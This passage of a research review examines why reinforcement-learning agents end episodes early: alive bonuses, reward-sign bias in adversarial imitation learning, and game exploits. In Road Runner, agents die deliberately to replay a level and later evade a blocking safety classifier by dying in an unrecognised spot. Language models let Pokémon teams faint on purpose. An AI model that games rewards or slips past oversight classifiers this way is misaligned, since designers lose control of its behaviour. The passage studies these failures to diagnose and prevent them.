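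Even without the bonus, a hopper could offset its highest possible control cost by moving forward at 0.003 metres a second. A designer would have to remove the bonus and greatly raise the control cost to create a strong incentive to fall.

Until version 5 of the task, a bug gave the hopper the bonus even on steps when it had already fallen. A fall normally ends the episode at once, so the bug usually added at most one extra bonus.

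The two-legged Walker2d has the same default bonus and control-cost weight, according to the Farama Foundation. The humanoid has larger values for both. TorchWM's *MuJoCo*, a guide to a third-party software package, gives example settings with a bonus of 5 and a weight of 0.1. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* lists 17 torques between −0.4 and 0.4, so with those settings the control cost can reach only about 0.27 a step.

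People who add their own robots to Gymnasium have to choose these values themselves. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a control-cost weight of 0 and increasing it as needed. With a weight of 0, the robot has no effort penalty to escape, although it may still face other penalties.

*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from recordings of human motion, gives the robot a constant survival reward at every step. The reward's stated purposes are to discourage premature termination and to keep the total reward positive. This suggests that designers still consider the incentive to end episodes early worth guarding against, but it doesn't show that a robot had learned to fall on purpose.

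### Training walkers without the bonus

If the alive bonus is what prevents deliberate falls, robots trained without it should sometimes learn to fall. Two published experiments removed the bonus, with different results.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) trained the hopper, walker and humanoid without an alive bonus. The experiments were designed to measure the effect of ending an episode when the robot falls, and the bonus would have made runs with and without early termination hard to compare. The standard learning method TD3 still learned to move the robots forward with early termination, but failed without it.

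The result shows that removing the bonus is not enough to make these robots fall. Their control costs are small and moving forward earns reward at every step, so even without the bonus, a robot that learns to walk has a positive return and no reason to fall.

*Learning to Locomote* reports a more direct test on a two-legged walker from PyBullet, a different simulator. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for effort, unnecessary collisions and pushing its joints towards their limits. The researchers trained it with TD3 and a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5, repeated each experiment 10 times, and excluded the bonus from all the scores.

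Walkers trained with a bonus of 1 scored far higher than the others. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, because standing earned plenty of reward. With no bonus, it got stuck falling forward.

The researchers explain the falls with no bonus by saying that a basic walking gait is too difficult to discover without it, although the falls look like an escape from costs. A walker that topples forward also earns some reward for its forward speed on the way down, so it might fall to earn that reward rather than to stop its costs.

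The walkers trained without a bonus could have earned more by walking than by falling, since those trained with a bonus of 1 scored higher even when the bonus was not counted. The walkers that fell were stuck in a false optimum, like the pendulum with θ near 0.5.

Neither experiment raised the control cost. A clearer test would remove the bonus, increase the control cost in stages and measure how soon the walker falls. A walker that falls to escape the cost should fall sooner as the cost rises, in whichever direction ends the episode fastest. If it falls for the forward reward, it should keep falling forward until the designer removes that reward. Until someone reports such a test, the claim that walkers fall to escape their motor costs rests on the pendulum calculation and practitioners' remarks and precautions.

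### When designers add a stopping rule

Designers can also end episodes early to make training more efficient. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) introduced LEAST ("learn to stop"), a method that cuts an episode short when it seems unlikely to be useful.

LEAST relies on the agent's Q-value, its estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. At each step i, it compares the current Q-value with ε_i, the median Q-value at the same step of recent episodes. It also checks how much the agent still has to learn from the situation, using the size of the error in its estimate. The weight ω_i is the median of past errors at that step divided by the current error. When ε_i is not negative, the episode stops if

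Q_i < ω_iε_i

Suppose the median is 50 and the current Q-value is 40. If the current error is typical, ω_i is 1, the threshold is 50, and the episode stops. If the error is twice as large as usual, ω_i is 0.5, the threshold drops to 25, and the episode continues because the agent may learn something new. When the median is negative, LEAST divides by ω_i instead of multiplying, so that an unusually large error still lowers the threshold.

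Liu and colleagues first tested LEAST in mazes with long dead ends, where it learned much more efficiently than the same algorithm without a stopping rule. It also improved learning speed and final scores on four simulated robot tasks with several standard algorithms. On one of them, a four-legged robot called Ant, the score depended on when the rule took effect, averaging about 6,836 when it began after 750,000 training steps but about 5,492 when it began after 250,000. They also found that LEAST can make scores more variable, and that an agent may return to the same poor behavior after a reset.

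They say ordinary agents suffer from the sunk cost fallacy, the human tendency to continue something because of what one has already invested in it. The comparison is loose, because past costs do not count towards a return. An ordinary agent in these tasks carries on because it has no action for stopping.

LEAST differs from self-termination because the designers supply the stopping rule, and the rule doesn't depend on whether stopping raises the agent's return. In the example, the agent expects a further return of 40, so under the break-even rule it should continue. LEAST stops it because another episode is likely to provide better training data.

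The stops could still affect what the agent learns, depending on how the learner records them. If it records them as terminal states in a task with mostly negative rewards, the agent could learn to get into bad situations to trigger the rule. The agent gains nothing by being stopped if the learner records the stops as truncations instead.

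## Imitation learning: rewards whose sign the algorithm sets

The designers of the walking tasks chose each reward by hand, so they could remove an incentive to fall by adding a bonus or reducing a penalty. In imitation learning, the rewards come from recordings of an expert, often because nobody can write down a good reward for the task. One popular family of methods uses a fixed formula to turn the recordings into rewards, and some formulas make every reward negative or every reward positive. Negative rewards may teach an agent to end its episodes early even though the expert never did, and positive rewards may teach it to put off an ending that the expert reached as fast as possible.

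### From a classifier to a reward

These methods are forms of adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent's policy network and a discriminator network against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act in ways that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent eventually matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every step.

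The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) warn in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that some papers, including the original GAIL paper, use D for the opposite probability, so their formulas look different.

The table compares three formulas for turning D into a reward, using natural logarithms and no discounting. The mixed formula comes from a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

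| Formula | Reward at D = 0.1 | Reward at D = 0.5 | Reward at D = 0.9 | Total for 10 steps at D = 0.5 | Total for 100 steps at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 | +6.9 | +69 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −6.9 | −69 |
| Mixed: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas give expert-like steps a higher reward than other steps. But even at D = 0.5, where the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent from the expert, the positive formula favours long episodes and the negative formula favours short ones.

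Suppose an expert walker stays up for 1,000 steps, and an agent copies it perfectly. Under the negative formula with γ = 0.99, the agent's return is about −69. If the agent instead falls over in 10 steps, and the discriminator assigns each step only a 1% probability of being the expert's, its return is about −44. The agent therefore does better by falling, even though the discriminator correctly rates those steps as unlike the expert's. Falling becomes worse than perfect imitation only if that probability drops below about 0.07% on each step.

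The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a version of GAIL that caps the reward from the positive formula, because that reward grows sharply as D approaches 1 and makes learning unstable. The capped rewards are still positive.

### A learned value for the end of an episode

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the bias to how these methods handle terminal states. The methods learn a reward for each ordinary step but assign zero reward after the episode ends, so the sign of the learned rewards determines whether ending the episode is attractive.

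They illustrated the problem with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. An agent takes a detour, moving from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives these outputs:

- 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, which makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps;
- 2/3 for the move to the goal, which makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's;
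- 0 for the move back to 1, which the expert never makes.

Under the positive formula, the moves earn about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. Delaying the goal raises the agent's return because going back carries no penalty and lets it collect a reward twice, so the agent avoids termination without having any survival drive.

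Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, generalised the argument. If a perfect discriminator gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other, looping forever yields a higher return than finishing the task whenever γ is above about 0.618. Most learners use a γ much closer to 1.

The mixed formula can also lead agents to end their episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its rewards at first are negative. They say agents commonly learn to avoid further penalties this way instead of imitating the expert.

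Their repair is to learn a reward for the state after the end as well. The method, called DAC, marks this state with an extra input and includes it in the data from both the expert and the agent. If an episode ends at step T, the return from the last step becomes

r_T + γr_end + γ²r_end + …

where r_end is the learned reward. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can learn that the end state is a sign of the agent. Suppose it outputs 0.1 there. Under the mixed formula, r_end is −2.2, and with γ = 0.99 the end is worth about −218, so falling no longer offers an escape. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, the agent earns the same reward per step before and after the end, and has no reason to prefer either.

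Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the effect of the sign alone. They trained the simulated hopper under the positive formula, without demonstrations, using an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The hopper therefore received +0.69 at every step, which worked as an alive bonus. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

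The positive formula failed on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations but no reward for the end state, the agent did not learn the expert's behaviour at all, while DAC learned it quickly. The end-state reward may not account for all of the improvement, because the published DAC algorithm also uses the mixed formula.

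Orsini and colleagues provide broader evidence from more than 500,000 agents trained on 10 simulated control tasks. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen. On those five, the positive formula did much better than the others without a learned end-state reward, but its advantage disappeared when one was added. This suggests that much of its success came from rewarding survival rather than imitation. The negative formula often did worst on these tasks, as it would if robots were falling to stop their penalties, but the researchers compared scores and did not establish why episodes ended.

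### A test with three states

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, adapts the three-state example into a direct test of the bias. The agent must move from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or enter a terminal state. Episodes last at most 10 steps. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the best policy is to move back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the best policy is to enter the terminal state as soon as possible.

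The imitation learners received demonstrations from an optimal expert instead of these rewards, and had to work out their own rewards from the demonstrations. Freire and colleagues tested three publicly available implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs of 500,000 steps for each task.

| Implementation of GAIL | EarlyTerm+, where the expert carries on | EarlyTerm−, where the expert leaves |
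|---|---|---|
| The imitation library | Matched the expert | Worse than random |
| Stable Baselines | Matched the expert | Worse than random |
| Justin Fu's inverse_rl | Worse than random | Matched the expert |

Freire and colleagues conclude that the first two programs bias rewards positively and that Fu's biases them negatively. In EarlyTerm+, the return depends only on how long the episode lasts. Fu's agents must therefore have ended their episodes sooner than random play would, even though the expert in their demonstrations never ended one early.

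This is the cleanest comparison available because it rules out most other explanations. The agents didn't have to balance a body or discover behaviour that was hard to find. Each program matched the expert on one version of the task, so all of them could learn it, and they failed in opposite ways. The simulated walkers that fell without an alive bonus, by contrast, might have fallen because walking was too hard to learn.

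The three programs may differ in more than the sign of their rewards, so the cause remains somewhat uncertain. Freire and colleagues mostly used the default settings and did not swap the reward formula within a single program. The task is also so small that the terminal state is never more than two moves away. In a larger task, an agent might have to learn a complicated movement before it could end an episode, and the discriminator's judgement of individual steps might outweigh the bias. The test shows that a biased reward can override demonstrations, but not how often it does so in realistic tasks.

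The same tasks exposed a fault in a program that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. It compared clips of equal length without accounting for some of them leading to an early ending. All clips then received the same reward, and the program kept the random reward it started with. Some runs matched the expert, and others did no better than random play.

### Tasks with good and bad endings

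DAC's fix works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or touches lava.

DAC uses the same end state for every outcome. If the expert always reaches the goal, being in the end state counts as evidence of expert behaviour, even for an agent that got there by touching the lava. The discriminator can still penalise the step into the lava, but the reward for being in the end state may outweigh that penalty. The negative formula favours the quickest ending, even if it is the wrong one.

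In tasks with wrong endings, both DAC and GAIL with the negative formula converged to suboptimal policies. Jena and colleagues averaged results over three runs and compared rewards and success rates, which do not show how often an agent walked into lava.

They recommend the mixed formula, which they call neutral. They assume a discriminator that gives +R for each expert action and −R for any other, so completing the expert's route earns more than any shortcut. This is compatible with the early endings that Kostrikov and colleagues describe, because those occur earlier in training, while this argument applies to a fully trained agent. If only 40% of an untrained agent's actions match the expert's, it earns an average of 0.4R − 0.6R = −0.2R a step and does better to end the episode than to continue.

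### Driving and robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have to correct for the bias. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, used AIRL to train simulated road users on recordings of real traffic. They write that the discriminator usually classifies steps correctly, which makes the average reward negative and often drives agents "to terminate as fast as possible", which a vehicle does by colliding or leaving the road.

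An earlier version of their method added 5 to every reward. A fixed number gives vehicles less reason to avoid crashes when the discriminator is more accurate, because the rewards are then lower. The new version recalculates the addition in each round n of training:

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n)

If the average reward is −4 and the target is 9, the method adds 13. On one dataset, replacing the fixed offset of 5 in an existing driving model with this adaptive one cut the collision rate from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the average error in a road user's final position rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres.

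Konstantinidis and colleagues say that adding a constant leaves the best behaviour, as judged by the discriminator, unchanged. As with the alive bonus, this is not true in general when episodes can end early. Their own results show that the constant can change behaviour. Higher targets generally made the vehicles more robust, but on the second dataset, targets above 9 made them follow the recorded traffic less closely. All the AIRL runs they compare include an offset, so their claim that vehicles crash to escape penalties is based on their description rather than on a measured case.

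Robot arms have the opposite problem when an episode ends only on success. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* that positive learned rewards give an agent an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete the task. Their method learns rewards without a discriminator, but the sign matters in the same way. As a remedy, they describe subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, so that none is positive and the robot gains by finishing.

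Both corrections require the designer to know whether a task's endings are failures or successes, and DAC was meant to remove that requirement. Researchers also have not settled on a formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a large language model to search for better ones.

### A "Done" action learned from demonstrations

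Designers can also let the agent learn from the expert when to stop. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) did this in BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". BabyAI normally ends an episode when the agent completes the task, but an imitation learner doesn't receive that signal of success. The researchers therefore gave the agent a Done action that ends the episode, and added it to the end of every demonstration.

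They used the positive formula but gave the reward only once, when the agent chose Done, partly to avoid the bias towards long episodes. The discriminator scored the whole episode, so the agent could not collect extra reward by wandering. They also trained a second discriminator to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, which reduced the reward for stopping too soon.

The table shows how often agents succeeded when Done ended the episode during training and when it did not.

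| Task | Done ends the episode | Done does not end the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 99.6% | 15.9% |

Żołna and colleagues say that ending episodes this way speeds up training because the agent experiences more episodes in the same number of steps. Unlike LEAST, which imposes a stopping rule from outside, this method makes stopping part of the agent's policy. The agent ends the episode for the reward, as in a payout case, but here the designers intended the ending and the expert demonstrated it.

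## Video games: dying to replay, respawn or score

In the BabyAI experiment, the designers wanted their agents to end episodes. Game designers usually intend death as a setback, but some games give a player who dies another chance at easy points, a better position or a bonus. A program that plays for the highest score may then learn to die. In most of the cases below, the program loses a life or some progress but the game continues, so the death doesn't end the episode.

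### Road Runner: dying to repeat an easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that the Coyote constantly chases. The bird scores points by eating birdseed and by knocking out the Coyote, and it usually loses a life by touching him. On Level 1, it can easily avoid him by running away.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to let the Coyote kill them on Level 1 of the video game Road Runner. If the agent dies at a precise moment, the game makes it repeat part of the level. The agent scores more by repeating that part than by moving on to Level 2, which it plays badly because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

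Road Runner is a restart case in which the agent loses a spare life and the game continues. The agent has to count the points that follow a death, which is consistent with its training settings. Saunders and colleagues list a rule that ends the episode at each lost life for their Space Invaders agent but not for their Road Runner agent. Losing a life seems to be the best policy in Road Runner, at least for an agent that hasn't mastered Level 2, although *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* had called such a situation difficult to imagine.

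### A second way to die

Saunders and colleagues used the Road Runner agents to test a safety method in which a person blocks an agent's disastrous actions until a trained classifier can take over. They counted every death on Level 1 as a disaster, so a perfect classifier would have prevented the exploit.

Their first classifier worked well early in training, when deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose. Videos showed that the classifier was still blocking the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers think the classifier missed these deaths because the bird's position looked so different from those in the training examples. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it.

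| Condition | Deaths on Level 1 per frame | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First classifier | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Retrained classifier | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The trip to the corner is the best evidence that some of these deaths were deliberate. After losing its usual way of dying, the agent learned a different one that had the same result, whereas a clumsy player might die anywhere. The behaviour also appeared late in training, when a merely clumsy player should have been dying less.

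The death rates in the table do not measure how often agents died on purpose. The first classifier's agent had a few spikes in its death rate before it learned the new exploit. Its reward fell during those spikes, so the researchers attributed them to other failures of the classifier. The agents that played without any blocking died on Level 1 more than 10,000 times. The researchers note that the game gives agents a reason to avoid these deaths, but these agents never become good enough to learn it.

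That note seems to conflict with the exploit, which gives agents a reason to die. But each could apply to different deaths, since an agent might run into the Coyote by accident at one moment and time its death carefully at another. The rate of 0.005 would then include both accidental and deliberate deaths in unknown proportions.

### When a death costs more than it can earn

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that could die on Level 1 but received a penalty for it. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score that agents achieved without any oversight. No replay could earn back that much, so an agent that maximised its return would never die to replay the level for more points.

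These agents died far fewer times in total than agents with no oversight, but their death rate did not appear to be falling to zero. The remaining deaths were probably not deliberate. The researchers report that, at random times, an agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and collect large negative rewards. Such a policy lowers the return, so it fails one of the conditions for deliberate self-termination.

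An experiment in Pong suggests a cause. The researchers penalised the agent for trying to move its paddle into an off-limits area at the bottom of the screen. Even after mastering the game, the agent occasionally tried to go there. To find out why, the researchers switched off further learning, the randomness in the agent's choice of actions, or both. The table shows the average number of attempts per episode.

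| Choice of action | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the agent's learning helped, but removing the randomness while it was still learning did not. The researchers conclude that the agent suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it, so the network gradually forgets them, and the agent has to enter the zone again to relearn to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

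They did not repeat this experiment in Road Runner, so forgetting is a likely but unproven explanation for the deaths there. Some deaths may also have gone unpenalised. If a classifier decided which deaths to penalise, an agent could still gain by dying in a way the classifier missed, as the blocked agent did in the corner of the screen.

The penalty is also an imprecise test of whether the other deaths were deliberate, because it discourages accidents as well as the exploit. A more precise test would give no points for replaying any part of Level 1, which would remove the reward for the exploit without adding a penalty for accidental deaths. After retraining, the carefully timed deaths should disappear, but the clumsy ones should remain.

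### Tracing the claim to earlier papers

Saunders and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning agents are known to discover the exploit, citing Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. An appendix to that paper sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. Road Runner is one of eight games in which an agent that usually takes its highest-rated action, and occasionally a random one, finds a "score exploit". Bellemare and colleagues define this as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They do not describe what the agents do in Road Runner and never mention deliberate deaths.

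Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, also mention a score exploit in Road Runner. They write that agents typically use it to outperform humans and that it differs greatly from human play, but they don't explain it. Their own agent first imitated a human player whose best score was 20,200, and later beat that score. They don't report whether it learned the exploit.

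Both papers therefore support the claim that agents find some exploit in Road Runner, but neither confirms that it involves dying. The evidence that it does is the account by Saunders and colleagues, who watched videos of their own agents.

The earlier papers might even describe a different exploit. Bellemare and colleagues report scores for agents whose training episodes ended at each lost life, which left them no reason to die for a replay. Agents trained this way on Road Runner with A3C, a standard learning method that Saunders and colleagues also used for the game, averaged 41,059 points. That is about twice the best human score that Hester and colleagues report, although the conditions of play may have differed. An agent can apparently outscore a person at Road Runner without any incentive to die, so a high score alone does not show that it used the exploit.

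The papers also disagree about whether such an exploit is the best way to score points. Bellemare and colleagues describe score exploits as optimal for the benchmark, though uninteresting to humans. Saunders and colleagues call dying on Level 1 a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck, which implies that an agent could score more by learning to play Level 2. If they are right, the agent is like the pendulum that keeps falling because small changes to its policy make things worse. Dying scores more than anything else it can currently do, but a better policy exists. Neither paper measures how much an agent would score by playing Level 2 well.

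### Dying to start the whole game again

Losing a life in Road Runner leaves the score and the rest of the game intact. Bellemare and colleagues stress that this is very different from starting a new episode, and give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms in which points are rare. After 200 million frames, agents averaged about 1,127 points if training episodes ended only at game over, but about 143 if episodes also ended whenever the agent lost a life. Both figures are for a version that sometimes randomly repeats the player's previous action. The researchers call the finding anecdotal.

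A game over erases all progress. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues predicted an endless cycle of deliberate game overs and designed their agent to prevent it. They did not report seeing it happen.

Their agent keeps one value estimate for the game's score and another for its bonus for unfamiliar situations, and adds them together:

V = V_score + V_bonus

Only the estimate of future bonuses continues past game over. Suppose the agent expects 30 points and a bonus of 4 from the opening of a new game. A game over is then worth about 4 to the agent, instead of the 34 it would be worth if the estimate of future points also continued, so it has no reason to restart for the points near the start.

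This protection works only for the game as a whole. In these experiments, losing a life did not end an episode, so any points the agent scored with its next life still counted, and the design would not have prevented the Road Runner exploit.

Burda and colleagues let the bonus continue past game over because they thought an agent would otherwise explore too cautiously. They imagine a player called Alice who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, and who loses the game if she fails. An ordinary learning agent would treat that as the loss of all future reward, but Alice loses only the time it takes to replay the opening, which she presumably finds dull by now.

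Whether rewards after game over count can change the agent's decision. Suppose a risky manoeuvre has a 20% chance of success and otherwise ends the game. Success is worth 50 in future bonuses, and playing safe is worth 12. If nothing counts after game over, the manoeuvre is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the agent plays safe. If the agent can instead return to the same place after 100 steps that earn no bonus, the 12 it could get there is discounted to about 4.4 with γ = 0.99. The manoeuvre is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 4.4 ≈ 13.5, and the agent should try it.

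Burda and colleagues tested the idea in Montezuma's Revenge with agents that received only the bonus. Agents that kept counting the bonus after game over found more rooms and scored more points than agents that stopped counting at game over. One run explored 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. When the researchers added the game's score to the rewards, agents that counted the bonus past game over still found more rooms, but the average score was about the same. They suggest that the score helped preserve useful behaviour in both groups.

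These results show that agents explore better when they lose less from a game over. The researchers measured rooms and scores rather than why games ended, so the results do not show that agents seek a game over. The predicted cycle would be easy to test in a game with a quick reward near the start and little to gain afterwards. An experimenter could train one group of agents to count the score earned after a game over and another to ignore it, then compare how soon their games end.

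### Curious agents and dangerous places

A bonus for unfamiliar situations can also make death rewarding for a while. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. Several of its peaks came when the agent lost a life, and others when it narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The bonus rewards rare events in general and shrinks as they become familiar, so an agent that kept dying in the same way would soon gain little from it.

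Once the same agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they tended to keep interacting with dangerous objects, often for no points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such situations remain unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. An agent that behaves this way may die more often, but its deaths are not self-termination if the reward comes from being near the danger, because dying would interrupt that reward.

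In their large-scale study of curiosity, by contrast, Burda and colleagues found that agents avoided death because it returned them to the familiar start of the game. The researchers had removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal a game's objective. In Breakout, for instance, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is +1 for each step it stays alive. Without the signal, the agents could learn to avoid death only by seeking what they still found unpredictable.

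Curious agents in the study prolonged games of Pong for this reason. The same network controlled both paddles, so points meant nothing and the researchers measured how long the games lasted instead. The rallies grew longer until the game program reached a limit, began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. Neither side had received a reward for winning or for keeping the game going.

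In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could score worse than one that acted at random. The researchers suggest this may be because the score has little to do with novelty or because the agent explores inefficiently. They report in general terms that curious agents avoid death but do not give death counts for each game, so it is unclear how many games this applies to.

### PlayFun: pausing Tetris and dying in Bubble Bobble

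A program can use death to its advantage without having learned to. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a method for playing Nintendo Entertainment System games. According to *Learnfun and Playfun*, Strange Loop's conference summary of the work, the method uses two programs. The first infers what counts as winning from a person's play, and the second, PlayFun, searches for the button presses that win the most.

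The first program represents winning as lexicographic orderings of numbers in the game's memory. Such an ordering compares the first number in each memory state and moves to the next only if there is a tie. For example, if the level number comes before the player's position, position 5 on level 2 ranks above position 90 on level 1. PlayFun can try different button presses from the same moment in the game, compare the results and choose among them.

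In Tetris, PlayFun pauses the game just before it would lose and leaves it paused. In Bubble Bobble, it lets its character die in order to reappear at the respawn point. The same kind of search can explain both behaviors. When every other choice in Tetris leads to a loss, pausing keeps the position from getting worse. In Bubble Bobble, death moves the character somewhere that presumably leads to better outcomes by the program's own measure.

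Instructions for a copy of the code on ecosyste.ms describe pausing similarly, without naming Tetris. According to them, pausing sometimes helps PlayFun play better because it can wait "when all its futures are bad", but a program that pauses a lot probably has no idea what it is doing. PlayFun builds its moves from short sequences of buttons that the human player pressed, so it can pause only if those sequences include the start button. A user can therefore prevent pausing by removing the start-button presses from the recording of the human's play.

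PlayFun is not a reinforcement learning agent and does not adjust a policy after each death. Its behaviour therefore fails the first test for deliberate self-termination, which requires the behaviour to be learned. It is still a useful comparison because the same program delays the end of one game but dies in Bubble Bobble to move its character. It chooses based on the position that each option leads to.

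### Q*bert: a death that earns another life

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase them. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is close behind. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns it enough points for an extra life.

In this case, what the agent gains by dying can fully make up for the lost life. If each jump loses one life and earns one back, the agent ends up with as many lives as before and a higher score. It can repeat this for as long as enemies follow it and the game keeps awarding extra lives.

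Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the agent with an evolution strategy rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, lets each of them play, and combines the best-scoring ones to make the next version. It does not need to estimate the value of each state. It compares total scores, so points scored after a lost life count in full as long as they belong to the same game.

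A reinforcement learning agent could in principle learn the same trick, but it would gain nothing from the extra life if its training episodes ended whenever it lost a life.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that evolution strategies learn to exploit the environment in some games, where they perform much better than traditional reinforcement learning, but can get stuck with poor solutions in others. The earlier classification by Bellemare and colleagues lists Q*bert among the games that are hard to explore despite frequent rewards, not among those with a score exploit. This fits the idea that simple exploration tends to miss the trick, although the classification is rough.

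The evidence for the Q*bert case comes from observed play, and the explanation is plausible because each jump brings a visible reward. An experimenter could test it by removing the points for killing the enemy and running the evolution again. If the agent had been jumping for the points and the extra life, the jumps should disappear.

### Language models playing Pokémon

In the Pokémon games, the player travels with a team of creatures that fight battles. If the whole team faints, the game moves the player back to a place where the team can recover. Informal accounts from 2025 describe language models that let their team faint on purpose to be moved this way. Like the deaths in Bubble Bobble, this changes the player's position without ending the game.

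The behaviour could come from training or from reasoning during play. A general-purpose language model may have read about the rules of Pokémon. If it is lost in a cave, it can work out that fainting would get it out, even if it has never received a reward for fainting. If the model's weights don't change while it plays, it cannot have learned the trick from the game's rewards during that playthrough. It would be following a plan, though the plan might be mistaken if the model is wrong about where the game will send it.

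To show that reward had taught a model to faint, researchers would have to train it on the game and find that it fainted more often as training went on. If the model writes a plan to faint before its team does, that suggests it reasoned its way to the choice, but earlier training may still have influenced it, and its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice. Researchers would learn more by comparing the same model in the same situation before and after training on the game, then retraining it in a version where being transported gives no advantage.

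## Informal reports and how they change in retelling

The agents that die in Road Runner and Q*bert do so to gain points. Outside imitation learning, the clearest accounts of an agent ending its episode to avoid further penalties are a researcher's anecdote about a colleague's agent and a news story about a simulated wolf.

### The agent that walked out of bounds

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a coworker who was teaching an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for leaving. Irpan writes that the final policy "learned to be suicidal" because negative rewards were plentiful, positive ones were too hard to get, and a quick exit worth 0 was better than a long episode that risked negative reward.

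This is an example of the break-even rule. Irpan doesn't report whether the coworker then tried a penalty for leaving, or whether the agent stopped leaving after any change to its rewards.

The meaning of "too hard" is also unclear. Perhaps no route through the room earned enough to cover the penalties along the way, so leaving was the best policy. Or perhaps a good route existed but the agent had never found it, which would make leaving a false optimum like the pendulum's. The coworker could have checked by steering the agent along a sensible route by hand and adding up the rewards, since a total above zero would show that leaving was not the best policy.

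Irpan says that the story is secondhand and that he has seen no video of it, but he believes it because his own experience with reinforcement learning makes it plausible. He also tells two other stories, one about a simulated robot arm that knocked over a table to bring its target closer and one about a simulated hand that threw a hammer at a nail instead of swinging it. In a note added later, he asks anyone who cites an example from his post to cite the paper it came from, but he names no paper for the agent in the room. The theory makes the anecdote easy to believe but can't confirm that it happened as described.

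Irpan also calls reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to earn more than the intended solution would, "the exception". Far more often, he writes, an agent settles on a poor solution because it explored too little or too much. One of his examples is a HalfCheetah that learned to move on its back. He guesses that it first found falling forward better than standing still, then discovered that a backflip earned a little more, and by then found it easier to wriggle forward upside down than to get up and run. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so it could not have been falling to escape penalties. Someone who saw only a video of the robot throwing itself over might still mistake this for self-termination.

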